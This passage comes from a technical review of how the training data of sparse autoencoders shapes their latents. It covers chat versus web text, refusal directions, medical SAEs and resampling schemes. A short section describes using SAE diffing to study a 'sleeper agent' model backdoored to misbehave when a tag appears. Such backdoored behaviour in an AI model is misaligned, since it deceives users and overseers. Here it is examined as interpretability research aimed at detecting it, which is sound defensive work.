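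Comparing the three dictionaries helps a little. They describe the same model, so if only the largest has a latent for a concept, the model must represent that concept, and the smaller dictionaries missed it for some reason other than its absence from the model. But concepts could still gain latents in order of how strongly the model represents them as dictionaries get larger, and oversampling would then help different concepts by different amounts.

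A reader's critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, questions whether larger dictionaries keep the concepts that smaller ones have. The critic looked for counterparts to 22 safety-related latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists for its smallest SAE, and found only 7 in the list for its largest. If frequency alone determined which concepts get a latent, nearly all 22 should have had a counterpart. But the paper's lists are not exhaustive, and a commenter gave an 80% chance that a full search would find at least some of the missing counterparts.

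Another commenter had trained an SAE entirely on chess data and found only chess latents. That fits the view that the SAE's training text determines which latents it learns, but the language model had also been fine-tuned on chess, so the same confound applies. A cleaner experiment suggested in the same discussion would be to train SAEs on mixtures of English and Arabic, raising the Arabic share until a latent for Arabic text appears. With the language model held fixed, only the SAE's training text could explain when the latent appears. Repeating this with dictionaries of several sizes would also show whether the required share is inversely proportional to the number of alive latents.

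## Training on text from the domain of interest

The simplest way to get a latent for a rare concept is to train the SAE on more text that contains it. Researchers have tried adding text on one topic to an ordinary training mix and replacing the mix with text from the domain they want to study. Both approaches change how often concepts appear in the data used to compute the SAE's loss, and neither requires changing the language model.

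If text from the domain makes up a share $m$ of training positions, and a concept occurs at a rate $r$ within that text and nowhere else, the concept's frequency is $mr$. For example, if a symptom occurs at one in 100,000 positions in medical text, and medical text makes up 0.1% of a web collection, the symptom's frequency is $10^{-8}$, well below the threshold for the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. Raising medical text to 10% of the mix reduces the share of all other text by only about a tenth, but it raises the symptom's frequency to $10^{-6}$, which is about the threshold for a dictionary with a million alive latents.

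A purely medical corpus would raise the frequency by another factor of ten, but it would exclude all other text. The symptom would still occur at only one position in 100,000, because medical text also contains commas, articles and stock phrases, which would be thousands of times as common as the symptom. Changing the topic therefore does little to reduce the competition from common tokens.

### Adding one topic

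In September 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that its 34-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had few latents specific to biological weapons. The most relevant latents covered resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general. The team then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix. Afterwards, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to one specific aspect of the topic, and another important latent responded to a different aspect.

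This fits the frequency argument, but the evidence is limited. The note describes a few latents without counting the specific ones before and after or giving the share of synthetic text in the mix. The team asks readers to treat such notes like preliminary results a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether adding biology text to an SAE's training mix makes its latents more useful. They trained classifiers on the latents' activations to separate harmful from harmless biology prompts, then tested them on several sets of prompts, most of them synthetic and one human-written. The extra biology text improved the classifiers on every set except the human-written one.

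The exception matters because the added text was also synthetic, so some of the improvement may come from latents for the style of synthetic prompts rather than for their subject. The researchers found that the classifiers relied on a latent for one stylistic quirk in the data, instructions about academic formatting that appeared mostly in harmless prompts.

In this work, a classifier that used latents scored 0.96 on prompts in other languages and encodings, while one that used the raw activation vectors scored 0.90. (The score, ROC AUC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.) The SAE's training mix was 90% biology text, but the comparison didn't include an SAE trained on an ordinary mix, so the difference of 0.06 doesn't measure what the biology text contributed. In a test with a million-latent SAE for Sonnet, raw activations did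 slightly better than latents on the human-written prompts, and the researchers call raw activations a strong baseline.

Other mixes contain far less of the target text. In 2025, researchers studied why chat models fine-tuned on narrow examples of bad behaviour, such as bad medical advice, misbehave more generally. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 131,072 latents on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 500 million positions. Roughly 70% of the positions came from The Pile, 30% from LMSYS-Chat-1M (conversations between users and chat models), and 0.5% from examples of the bad behaviour.

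The added text makes up half a percent of the sample, or 2.5 million positions. If the threshold of one over the number of alive latents applies here, a concept needs about 3,800 occurrences in the whole sample for an even chance of getting a latent. A concept found only in the added text would therefore have to be present at about one in 650 of that text's positions. That is plausible for a concept that most of the examples share, but less plausible for the details of individual examples.

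The chat text may have mattered more than the half percent. In a preliminary comparison of four training mixes, SAEs trained on pretraining text yielded substantially fewer misalignment-related latents than those trained on chat text.

### Chat text against web text

Replacing the whole corpus allows a clearer comparison. In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. Each SAE was trained on 400 million tokens, one on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and the other on web text from The Pile. Both had 32,768 latents and the same settings. The researchers put the web passages into the model's chat format, as if a user had typed them, so both training sets included the markers that open and close a turn.

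| Training text | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chat | chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| web | chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% |
| chat | web | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% |
| web | web | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% |

On each kind of text, the SAE trained on that kind explained about six or seven points more variance than the other SAE and used fewer latents. The evaluation covered only 20 passages of each kind and one SAE per corpus, so small differences in the table mean little.

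These averages can't tell us whether a particular concept gained a latent. For that, the researchers looked at refusal, the tendency of chat models to decline harmful requests. Earlier work had found that a single direction in the activations largely controls it. To compute this direction, they took the mean activation just before the model's reply to harmful requests and subtracted the mean for harmless requests, using 64 pairs. The same calculation with reconstructed activations gives

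$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i ,$$

where $\bar{f}_i$ is the mean activation of latent $i$ on each set of requests and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The decoder's offset cancels out.

The researchers took the latents with the largest differences and refitted their coefficients to approximate the true refusal direction as closely as possible. It took more than 32 latents from the web SAE to approximate it better than a single latent from the chat SAE, which fired at the end of harmful requests. The two most important latents from the web SAE were less related to refusal. One often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry. The web SAE also had a latent that fired on words such as "bomb", which the researchers interpret as a broader concept of harm.

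They think frequency explains the difference, because text about harm is fairly common on the web but harmful instructions are much rarer. By the same threshold, a dictionary of this width would need about 12,000 harmful requests in 400 million tokens for an even chance of learning a latent for them. Conversations with chat models could plausibly contain that many, but web passages in chat format probably don't, since few of them contain requests.

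Other differences between chat and web text might also have helped. But an SAE trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, also reconstructed the refusal direction better than the web SAE did, so the chat SAE's advantage didn't depend on the assistant's replies.

Both SAEs describe the same language model, so unlike in the chess example, the model's own training can't explain the difference between them. Two more SAEs were trained on the base model, the version before chat training, using the same two sets of text. The base-model SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so for this concept the training text mattered more than the model version.

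In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the same two effects in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on the base models, using 2 billion tokens of pretraining text, and applied them to chat text and to the chat versions of the models. Switching to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching to the chat model added 2 to 3 more.

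SAEs trained directly on the chat models with chat text did even better. They explained about 9 percentage points more variance than the transferred SAEs, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens.

The Qwen 2.5 models were an exception, with little loss from switching to either the chat model or chat text. Galichin and colleagues suggest that Qwen's base models had already trained on many conversations, which could explain why switching to the chat model mattered so little. It's less clear that this explains the small effect of switching to chat text, because the SAEs had still trained only on pretraining text.

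They conclude that base-model SAEs carry over well to chat models, and that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate instead of creating new ones. Average reconstruction supports the first claim, but their test of refusal in Gemma 2 2B shows its limits. The best single latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the refusal direction, and a combination of 64 latents reached 0.51. They interpret these latents as existing features that fine-tuning repurposed. But a dictionary without a latent for refusal would also have to approximate the refusal direction with many other latents, as the web SAE for Qwen did.

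### Keeping dialogues separate

How researchers divide chat text into passages also matters. For SAE training, they usually join documents end to end and cut the result into blocks of equal length, as in pretraining. A block may then contain two unrelated dialogues, and the model's activations for the second can depend on the first.

In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran each dialogue through the model separately, a method they call FAST (Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training). They tested it on instruct models, which have been fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared FAST with training on blocks of joined web text and on blocks of the same dialogues joined together, to separate the effect of the text from the effect of joining it. Every SAE was trained on 41 million tokens. The table gives some results for SAEs with an L1 penalty and, in the last row, the share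 of latents that scored at least 4 out of 5 for interpretability. The paper reports errors as base-2 logarithms (5.1985, 1.5093 and 0.6468 for the first row), but the table shows the errors themselves.

| Measure | Web text in blocks | Dialogues in blocks | Separate dialogues (FAST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on special tokens, Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Squared error on all tokens, Llama 3.2 3B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
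| High-quality latents, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.0% | 10.2% | 21.1% |

Special tokens include the markers that structure a conversation. Ordinary web text contains hardly any of them, so an SAE trained on it rarely has to reconstruct them. Training on dialogues instead reduced the error on special tokens by a factor of 13, and separating the dialogues reduced it by another factor of 1.8. Over all tokens, the same two changes reduced the error by only about 15% and 2%.

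The interpretability scores followed a different pattern. Switching to dialogues raised the share of high-quality latents by 3 percentage points, and separating the dialogues raised it by another 11, so most of the gain was unrelated to how often the dialogues' concepts occurred. The scores are rough, though, because GPT-4o rated each latent using only the five passages that activated it most strongly, which reveal little about its weaker activations.

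FAST allowed dialogues of up to 8,192 tokens, while the blocks had 2,048. To check whether this difference explained the improvement, Li and colleagues limited FAST to 2,048 tokens in one test on Llama 3.1 8B. FAST kept nearly all its advantage over dialogues in blocks.

The researchers attribute FAST's advantage to less noise in the gradient. In another test, they put 512 unrelated tokens before each dialogue and measured the squared length of the average gradient relative to the gradient's variance. This ratio fell during the first 100 training steps, as they had predicted. But they calculated reconstruction error separately for each dialogue, which suggests that they ran the test dialogues separately too. If so, part of FAST's advantage comes from training on text prepared the same way as the test text.

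### An SAE for medicine

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on medical text alone. They combined about 195,000 questions and answers, mostly from medical exams, into a dataset of roughly 50 million tokens. They then trained JumpReLU SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and compared them with general SAEs of similar width from Gemma Scope.

At every L0, the medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the general ones. They also recovered more of the model's prediction loss. Training used 49 million tokens, nearly the whole dataset, so little unseen text remained for testing. The comparison is also less controlled than the experiment with Qwen because its SAEs came from two separate training efforts.

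The listed latents suggest where the additional capacity went. The medical SAE had latents for taste sensations, infectious mononucleosis, a laboratory test for bacteria, and the hair cells of the inner ear. The Gemma Scope examples, also shown on medical text, include latents for "often", "overall", "a" and "an", and forms of "get" and "used".

Training on a medical corpus still produces latents for word patterns. The medical list includes one for negation, one for conjunctions and prepositions such as "except", and one for the letters "lapse", which fires on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus.

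O'Neill and colleagues report that the medical latents were easier to describe overall. But the published examples in each list have an average F1 score of 0.95, so these scores alone don't show which list is more useful to a doctor.

The researchers also examined what each SAE failed to reconstruct. If the dictionary lacks latents for some of the directions in the text, a linear map should be able to predict part of the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$. Less of the medical SAEs' error was predictable this way. The researchers conclude that these SAEs captured most of the linear structure in medical text.

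Another of their measurements complicates that conclusion. When they added the linear map's prediction of the error to each reconstruction, the medical SAEs left a larger share of variance unexplained than the general SAEs did, even though the medical SAEs' reconstructions had been better before the correction. The linear correction therefore improved the general SAEs more than specialised training did. The general SAEs may have done worse partly because they systematically distort directions that are common in medical text, which a linear map can correct without adding latents for clinical concepts.

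The small training set is another reason for caution about individual latents. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on much less data often reconstructed activations nearly as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but the latents needed more data to stabilize. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents with a strict one-to-one match was 2% at 5 million tokens and only 29% at 50 million.

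The medical SAEs were trained on 49 million tokens and those in the FAST study on 41 million. If the same pattern holds, more data may change many of their latents while improving reconstruction only slightly. However, a narrow corpus may need fewer tokens than a broad one because it covers fewer concepts.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared ways of selecting the training data. Random samples usually gave better reconstruction, as one would expect, since they keep the original frequencies. Samples chosen for diversity often gave higher automated interpretability scores.

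### Fine-tuning an existing SAE

Training an SAE from scratch on one domain gives up a dictionary that may already be good for general text. Researchers can instead continue training the existing SAE on new text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to study how fine-tuning changes a language model. They started with an SAE with 256,000 latents, and the new text made up 1% of the training mix. Latents keep their places in the dictionary while the SAE is fine-tuned, so the researchers could compare each one's direction before and after to find those that had changed most.

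Their test case was a "sleeper agent", a model trained to misbehave when a certain tag appears in its prompt. The new text consisted of examples of this behaviour. They fine-tuned the SAE on the new text and the sleeper agent's activations in separate stages, which let them look for latents that changed in response to both. Some of these latents represented the situation as a whole. One fired only when the text stated that the tag was absent.

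As a control, the researchers used the same text with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper agent. The latents that changed most now fired mainly on single words from the new text, because this model had never learned what the tag meant.

The control also shows that counting latents related to a topic can be misleading. Claude flagged 17% of the most-changed latents as related to the new text in the control, compared with 12% for the sleeper agent, even though the control's latents were less meaningful.

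Fine-tuning the whole SAE may also damage latents that already work. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) proposes leaving the old SAE unchanged and training a second one on its errors in the new domain. If $S$ is the old SAE and $B$ the new one, training minimises

$$\lVert (x - S(x)) - B(x) \rVert_2^2$$

together with the usual pressure towards sparsity, and the combined reconstruction is $S(x) + B(x)$. The new SAE has no decoder offset, so its output is zero if none of its latents fire. The old reconstruction then stays exactly as it was.

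In the earlier formula, where a latent's value is $p_c D_c$, domain text raises $p_c$ for the domain's concepts. Training on the old SAE's errors also changes $D_c$, because the old SAE has already removed much of the error in common contexts. A rare concept that it misses entirely has more error left to remove, so the concept ranks higher than it would in a dictionary trained from scratch. The new SAE can still use latents to reduce the error that remains in common contexts.

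Smith and colleagues compared fine-tuning existing SAEs on chat data with training new ones on it from scratch, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The original Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, much like the web SAE in the Qwen experiment. Both methods made the SAEs better at detecting harmful intent in prompts, by similar amounts.

The researchers also tried resetting a share of the latents before fine-tuning, in case the existing ones had become too fixed to learn new concepts. This made no clear difference to detection and lowered the interpretability scores. They suggest that the reset latents had too little training to match those they replaced. As a default, they recommend taking an SAE trained on pretraining text and fine-tuning it on a small amount of chat data.

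In a variation similar to Anthropic's oversampling, they added the prompts used to train their harmful-intent detectors to the fine-tuning data, repeating them different numbers of times. This had no statistically significant effect, although the measurements were noisy. Anthropic did see gains from oversampling, but its extra text covered a narrow topic on which the original SAE had few latents. Requests with harmful intent may already have been common enough in the chat data.

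### Performance on a practical task

In the same study, Smith and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one set of prompts could recognise harmful intent in prompts from other sources. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with a ROC AUC above 0.999. The best single latent did much worse, and fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained probes on the SAEs' reconstructions. On the unfamiliar prompts, a probe on the original SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the raw activations, and one on a fine-tuned SAE's reconstructions scored 0.039 lower. Fine-tuning therefore recovered about a fifth of the loss. It seems to have helped more by concentrating information about harmful intent in single latents than by restoring missing information.

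Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the remaining gap. The SAE may lack some of the relevant directions, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even an ideal SAE would fall short. Partly because of these results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Anthropic's classifiers compared more favorably with classifiers trained on raw activations, at least on synthetic prompts. They used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helped much more on Anthropic's task than on Google DeepMind's. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind suspect it helped less on their task because their model already gathers the relevant information at the end of the user's turn.

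Labelled examples of a known concept can train a probe directly, without an SAE or a special training mix. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows in advance which concepts to look for. While comparing latents on harmful and harmless prompts, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated the two responded to question marks. Only their harmless prompts contained questions, a flaw in the data that they say they might otherwise have missed.

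## Choosing which token positions enter training

Commas and other common tokens dominate the training data whichever corpus researchers choose, but researchers can change that balance by selecting individual token positions. They run the language model on whole passages as usual, then train the SAE on only some of the activation vectors. A comma whose vector is excluded still affects the vectors at later positions, because the comma was part of the model's input.

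### Drawing examples more often or weighting them more

Suppose that a context class $c$ fills a share $p_c$ of positions and has a mean loss $L_c$, but we want it to count as if it filled a share $q_c$. One way is to draw examples so that class $c$ comes up with probability $q_c$, which makes the expected loss $\sum_c q_c L_c$. The other is to leave the sample alone and multiply each example's loss by $q_c/p_c$:

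$$\sum_c p_c\,\frac{q_c}{p_c}\,L_c = \sum_c q_c L_c .$$

The expected losses and expected gradients are identical. If $q_c$ is the same for every class, rare and common classes count equally. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) uses this identity for a different problem, removing some of the specialised subnetworks (experts) from a language model. Its inverse-frequency weights stop the most heavily used experts from dominating the reconstruction loss.

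Resampling and reweighting still differ in how noisy the gradients are, as An, Ying and Zhu (2020) explain in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. If every example in class $c$ has the gradient $g_c$, the average squared gradient length for a single example is

$$\sum_c q_c \lVert g_c\rVert^2 \ \text{ with resampling,} \qquad \sum_c \frac{q_c^2}{p_c} \lVert g_c\rVert^2 \ \text{ with reweighting.}$$

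Suppose we raise a rare class's share 100-fold. With reweighting, the class comes up as rarely as before, but each occurrence moves the SAE's weights 100 times as far under plain gradient descent. Its term in the sum is therefore 100 times as large as with resampling.

An and colleagues show the consequences in a toy problem with one parameter and two minima. The better minimum belongs to a group that should make up 60% of the data but makes up only 10% of the sample. Training that started close to the better minimum stayed there with resampling, but with reweighting and a learning rate of 0.5, it left after a few steps and ended at the worse minimum.

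SAE training averages over thousands of examples per step and mostly uses Adam, which limits the size of each update, so the difference may be smaller for SAEs. But even large batches usually contain no example of a very rare class, so its reweighted gradient is still absent from most steps and large when it appears.

Resampling can call for more examples of a term than the sample contains. If a term occurs 500 times in the sample and we draw it 5,000 times, the SAE trains on each occurrence about ten times, and the repeats add no new information. Some repetition was normal in early work. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, trained on 5 million to 50 million vectors and went through them up to three times. To get new occurrences, researchers must run the language model on more text and discard most of the common positions.

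### Square-root sampling

Giving every token equal weight would make a one-off misspelling count as much as the comma. A milder option is to draw each token in proportion to the square root of its frequency, $q_c \propto \sqrt{p_c}$. Suppose the comma fills 4% of positions and a technical term fills one in a million. The comma is 40,000 times as common as the term, but after square-root sampling it is only 200 times as common:

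$$\frac{0.04}{0.000001} = 40{,}000, \qquad \frac{\sqrt{0.04}}{\sqrt{0.000001}} = \frac{0.2}{0.001} = 200 .$$

To do this without repeating examples, we could keep every occurrence of the term and one comma in 200. With the Zipf vocabulary from the first section, we would keep about 12% of all positions, so filling a sample of 500 million positions would take roughly 4.2 billion tokens of text. The term's share of the sample would rise about eightfold and the comma's would fall about 24-fold, so the drop in common tokens would contribute more to the rebalancing than the gain in rare ones.

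The term would appear about 4,000 times in training instead of 500, which should help the SAE learn its direction. The effect on the dictionary is less obvious, because square-root sampling keeps tokens in the same order of frequency. If each token needed one latent, the dictionary would have room for the same tokens as before. Square-root sampling frees room when common tokens would otherwise take many latents. In the formula of Michaud and colleagues with $\beta = 1$, a concept 40,000 times as common as another gets 200 times as many latents, but only 14 times as many after square-root sampling.

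### Rare concepts in common words

Balancing tokens doesn't necessarily help a rare concept expressed in common words. If a concept is present at a share $r_c$ of the occurrences of token $c$, its frequency in the new sample is

$$\sum_c q_c\, r_c .$$

Balancing the tokens can make a rare concept much rarer. Suppose a concept is present at one comma in 100,000, perhaps in some legal formula, and nowhere else. Its original frequency is $4 \times 10^{-7}$. The square-root sample contains 24 times fewer commas, so the concept's frequency falls to about $1.7 \times 10^{-8}$.

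Harmful requests pose a similar problem because they can consist entirely of ordinary words. The refusal latent in the Qwen experiment fired at the end of the request, where the token indicates little about what the user asked for. Balancing could also produce more single-token latents, since rare names and word fragments would appear more often. To balance the concepts themselves, we would need to recognise them in advance.

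No published experiment seems to have tested token balancing directly, by capping or evening out the share of tokens such as punctuation in SAE training. Dooms and Wilhelm attribute many of the latents they found in GPT-2 to the imbalance between tokens, but their remedy changes the SAE, not the training sample.

They also identify an imbalance between positions. A vector depends only on the tokens up to its own position, so every passage supplies the same vector for the opening marker, plus one vector for the marker followed by a single token. In the 256-token passages they used, the opening marker accounts for 0.4% of the examples, which would be about 2 million copies of the same vector in a sample of 500 million positions.

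### Leaving out the first position

Researchers commonly exclude such positions. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes removing the beginning- and end-of-sequence markers before training. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), the training procedure drops the first position of every sequence, whatever token is there, so a 2,048-token sequence yields 2,047 vectors.

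The main reason is that, in many transformers, a few of the numbers in the first position's vector become enormous. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) explains that the scaling step before each attention layer makes these vectors nearly identical, regardless of the token. Attention heads then direct much of their attention to that position, which researchers call an attention sink.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink keeps the model from mixing information between tokens too much. If a model always saw a beginning marker in training, the sink depends on that marker. Otherwise, it forms at whichever token comes first. The pattern persists in newer models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2025) reports massive activations at the beginning marker in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B.

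Squared error grows with the square of a vector's length, so these positions can dominate the loss even though they are uncommon. In the earlier notation, $p_c$ is small but $D_c$ is huge. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) measures how much of the variance in a middle layer lies along a single direction, with and without the special positions. The table gives the results for passages of up to 128 tokens.

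| Model | All positions | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, little more than 1% of positions produced nearly all the variance. In Pythia and Qwen, massive activations also occur outside the first position, so some researchers exclude that position and also drop any vector above a certain length.

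At positions with massive activations, TopK SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents to reconstruct the dominant direction. These were only about 1% of the alive latents, so they took up little of the dictionary. Massive activations had a much larger effect on explained variance. An SAE for Qwen explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

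Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs after excluding all vectors more than ten times the median length. On ordinary positions, the error outside the dominant direction fell by only 0.4% to 1.5% in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. In Qwen it rose by 23%, for no obvious reason. Excluding the long vectors therefore frees little capacity for anything else, including rare concepts.

An SAE trained with some positions excluded needs the same exclusions during use. When the researchers replaced the vectors at all positions with SAE reconstructions, GPT-2's prediction loss was 5.32 with the filtered SAE and 4.11 with the ordinary one. They found a similar problem in Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained without extremely long vectors. At layer 7 of Qwen3 8B, one of them left 24% of the variance unexplained on ordinary positions. Including the other 0.8% of positions raised this to 102%,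 which is worse than always predicting the mean.

The researchers' solution is to keep every position but subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. This reduced the error in the rest of the vector by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models they tested.

### Random and farthest-point samples

Positions can also be chosen by their activation vectors, without looking at the tokens. Ghosh and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in their study of how much data an SAE needs. Random sampling keeps all frequencies the same on average. Farthest-point sampling starts with a set $S$ of chosen vectors and repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest neighbour in the set:

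$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x}\ \min_{s \in S}\ \mathrm{distance}(x, s).$$

Once the set contains a few vectors from a common context, similar vectors are close to ones already chosen. The method therefore partly counteracts frequency without needing labels.

The researchers trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on middle layers of Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. The dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 latents, and the text came from FineWeb, a large web collection. After removing beginning-of-sequence tokens and activation vectors more than ten times the reference length, they kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the positions in each fresh batch, for totals of 5, 25 and 50 million. They also trained a reference SAE on all 500 million positions.

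The table shows results for one configuration, a BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents and a target of 80 active ones. The spurious-correlation score measures whether deleting a few latents makes a classifier stop using an irrelevant clue but keep using the relevant one.

| Positions | Selection | Loss recovered | Spurious-correlation score | Interpretability score | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
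| 5 million | random | 0.979 | 0.352 | 0.815 | 80 |
| 5 million | farthest-point | 0.951 | 0.243 | 0.819 | 51 |
| 50 million | random | 0.985 | 0.356 | 0.835 | 80 |
| 50 million | farthest-point | 0.979 | 0.285 | 0.853 | 58 |
| 500 million | all | 0.987 | 0.354 | 0.821 | 80 |

Training on a random 1% of the data nearly matched the reference on loss recovered. Farthest-point samples did worse than random ones on this measure at every size, and they generally did worse on tests that intervene on latents, most clearly on the spurious-correlation score. But they produced higher automated interpretability scores in 79% of matched comparisons across all models and SAE types.

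Farthest-point sampling also selected longer vectors. In Gemma, their average length was 29% above that of the full data at 5 million positions and 19% above it at 50 million. At 5 million, the average was 34% above that of the full data in Qwen and 24% above it in Pythia. Random samples matched the full data almost exactly.

This bias toward length limits how much the method can help with rare concepts. Distance depends on the whole vector, so an unusual length makes a vector stand out far more than a concept that accounts for a thousandth of its squared length.

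### Better latents or easier ones to describe

The farthest-point SAEs may score higher on interpretability partly because they are sparser. In the table, they have 51 to 58 active latents per position instead of 80, probably because a firing threshold learned from long vectors is too high for ordinary ones. Sparser SAEs tend to score higher in general. Among the ReLU SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on all 500 million positions, the score rose from 0.71 with 1,290 active latents per position to 0.85 with 84.

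The published results allow a rough correction for differences in sparsity. At 50 million positions, a BatchTopK SAE with a target of 160 active latents scored 0.811 with farthest-point sampling and 0.778 with random sampling, but the farthest-point SAE had an L0 of only 116. Interpolating between the random-sampling SAEs with L0s of 80 and 160 gives about 0.805 at an L0 of 116, so most of the gain disappears. For a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents, nearly all of the gain remains after the same correction (0.856 with farthest-point sampling against about 0.826 with random sampling), so sparsity does not fully explain the results.

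Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the latents were better in general by measuring how well a single latent could recognise a concept chosen in advance. In paired tests on Gemma's ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, farthest-point sampling never improved the average result, and it was significantly worse in two of the six comparisons.

ReLU SAEs trained on the two larger farthest-point samples also had more feature absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific one fires instead. Narrow latents are often easier to describe, so absorption could raise the interpretability score while making the dictionary less useful. The lower L0 may have caused some of the absorption. On this evidence, farthest-point sampling mostly makes latents easier to describe, though the Matryoshka SAEs may be an exception.

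### Similar scores from different latents

The study also tested whether smaller random samples produce the same latents as the full data. The researchers paired each latent one-to-one with a latent in the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as strictly matched if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table shows the share of strictly matched latents.

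| Model and SAE type | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

For Gemma's BatchTopK SAE at 5 million positions, the two pairings agreed for 67% of the latents, but the directions were usually too different for a strict match. Agreement alone is weak evidence that paired latents have similar meanings. In one ReLU example with moderate similarity, a latent for medical words, especially about cancer, was paired with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

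Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which Llama 3 8B SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds shared only about 30% of their latents. Without a second reference SAE trained on 500 million positions, it is hard to know how far 29% is from the highest match we could expect.

The SAEs trained on smaller samples may also have had less training. The paper describes the number of optimisation steps as fixed, but it also says that each selected activation was used once. With a batch size of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps, compared with 244,000 for the reference. If these SAEs took fewer steps, some of the mismatch comes from latents that were not fully trained.

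Rare concepts probably also account for some of it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that latents differing between seeds are concentrated at low firing rates. Ghosh and colleagues don't break down their matches by firing rate, but a concept that occurs 500 times in their full data occurs about five times in the smallest random sample.

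## Giving rare features more weight in the loss or the update

Researchers can make rare cases count for more during training instead of selecting positions. A tilted loss gives extra weight to inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. A natural-gradient update keeps the loss weighting unchanged and takes larger steps for latents that rarely fire. Neither method needs token counts or concept labels.

### Specialised SAEs

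In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) combine a tilted loss with text retrieval. They start with a general SAE and a small seed of text about one topic, search a large corpus for similar passages, and fine-tune the SAE on what they find. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens from research papers to retrieve 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, then fine-tuned a Gemma 2B SAE with 16,384 latents for 1,000 steps.

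They compared keyword search with dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each passage into a vector and the search picks the vectors most similar to the seed's. They also tried reranking the candidates by

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z'),$$

where $L$ is the SAE's loss, $z$ a candidate and $z'$ the seed. A large positive value means that a training step on the candidate would also lower the loss on the seed.

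The researchers measured how well Gemma predicted physics text when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the model's activations. Dense retrieval beat keyword search, and both beat fine-tuning on the whole of OpenWebText. Reranking added little to dense retrieval. Keyword search did much worse on physics instructions than on research papers. Training repeatedly on the seed also helped on papers and hurt on instructions, which suggests the SAE had partly learned the format of the papers.

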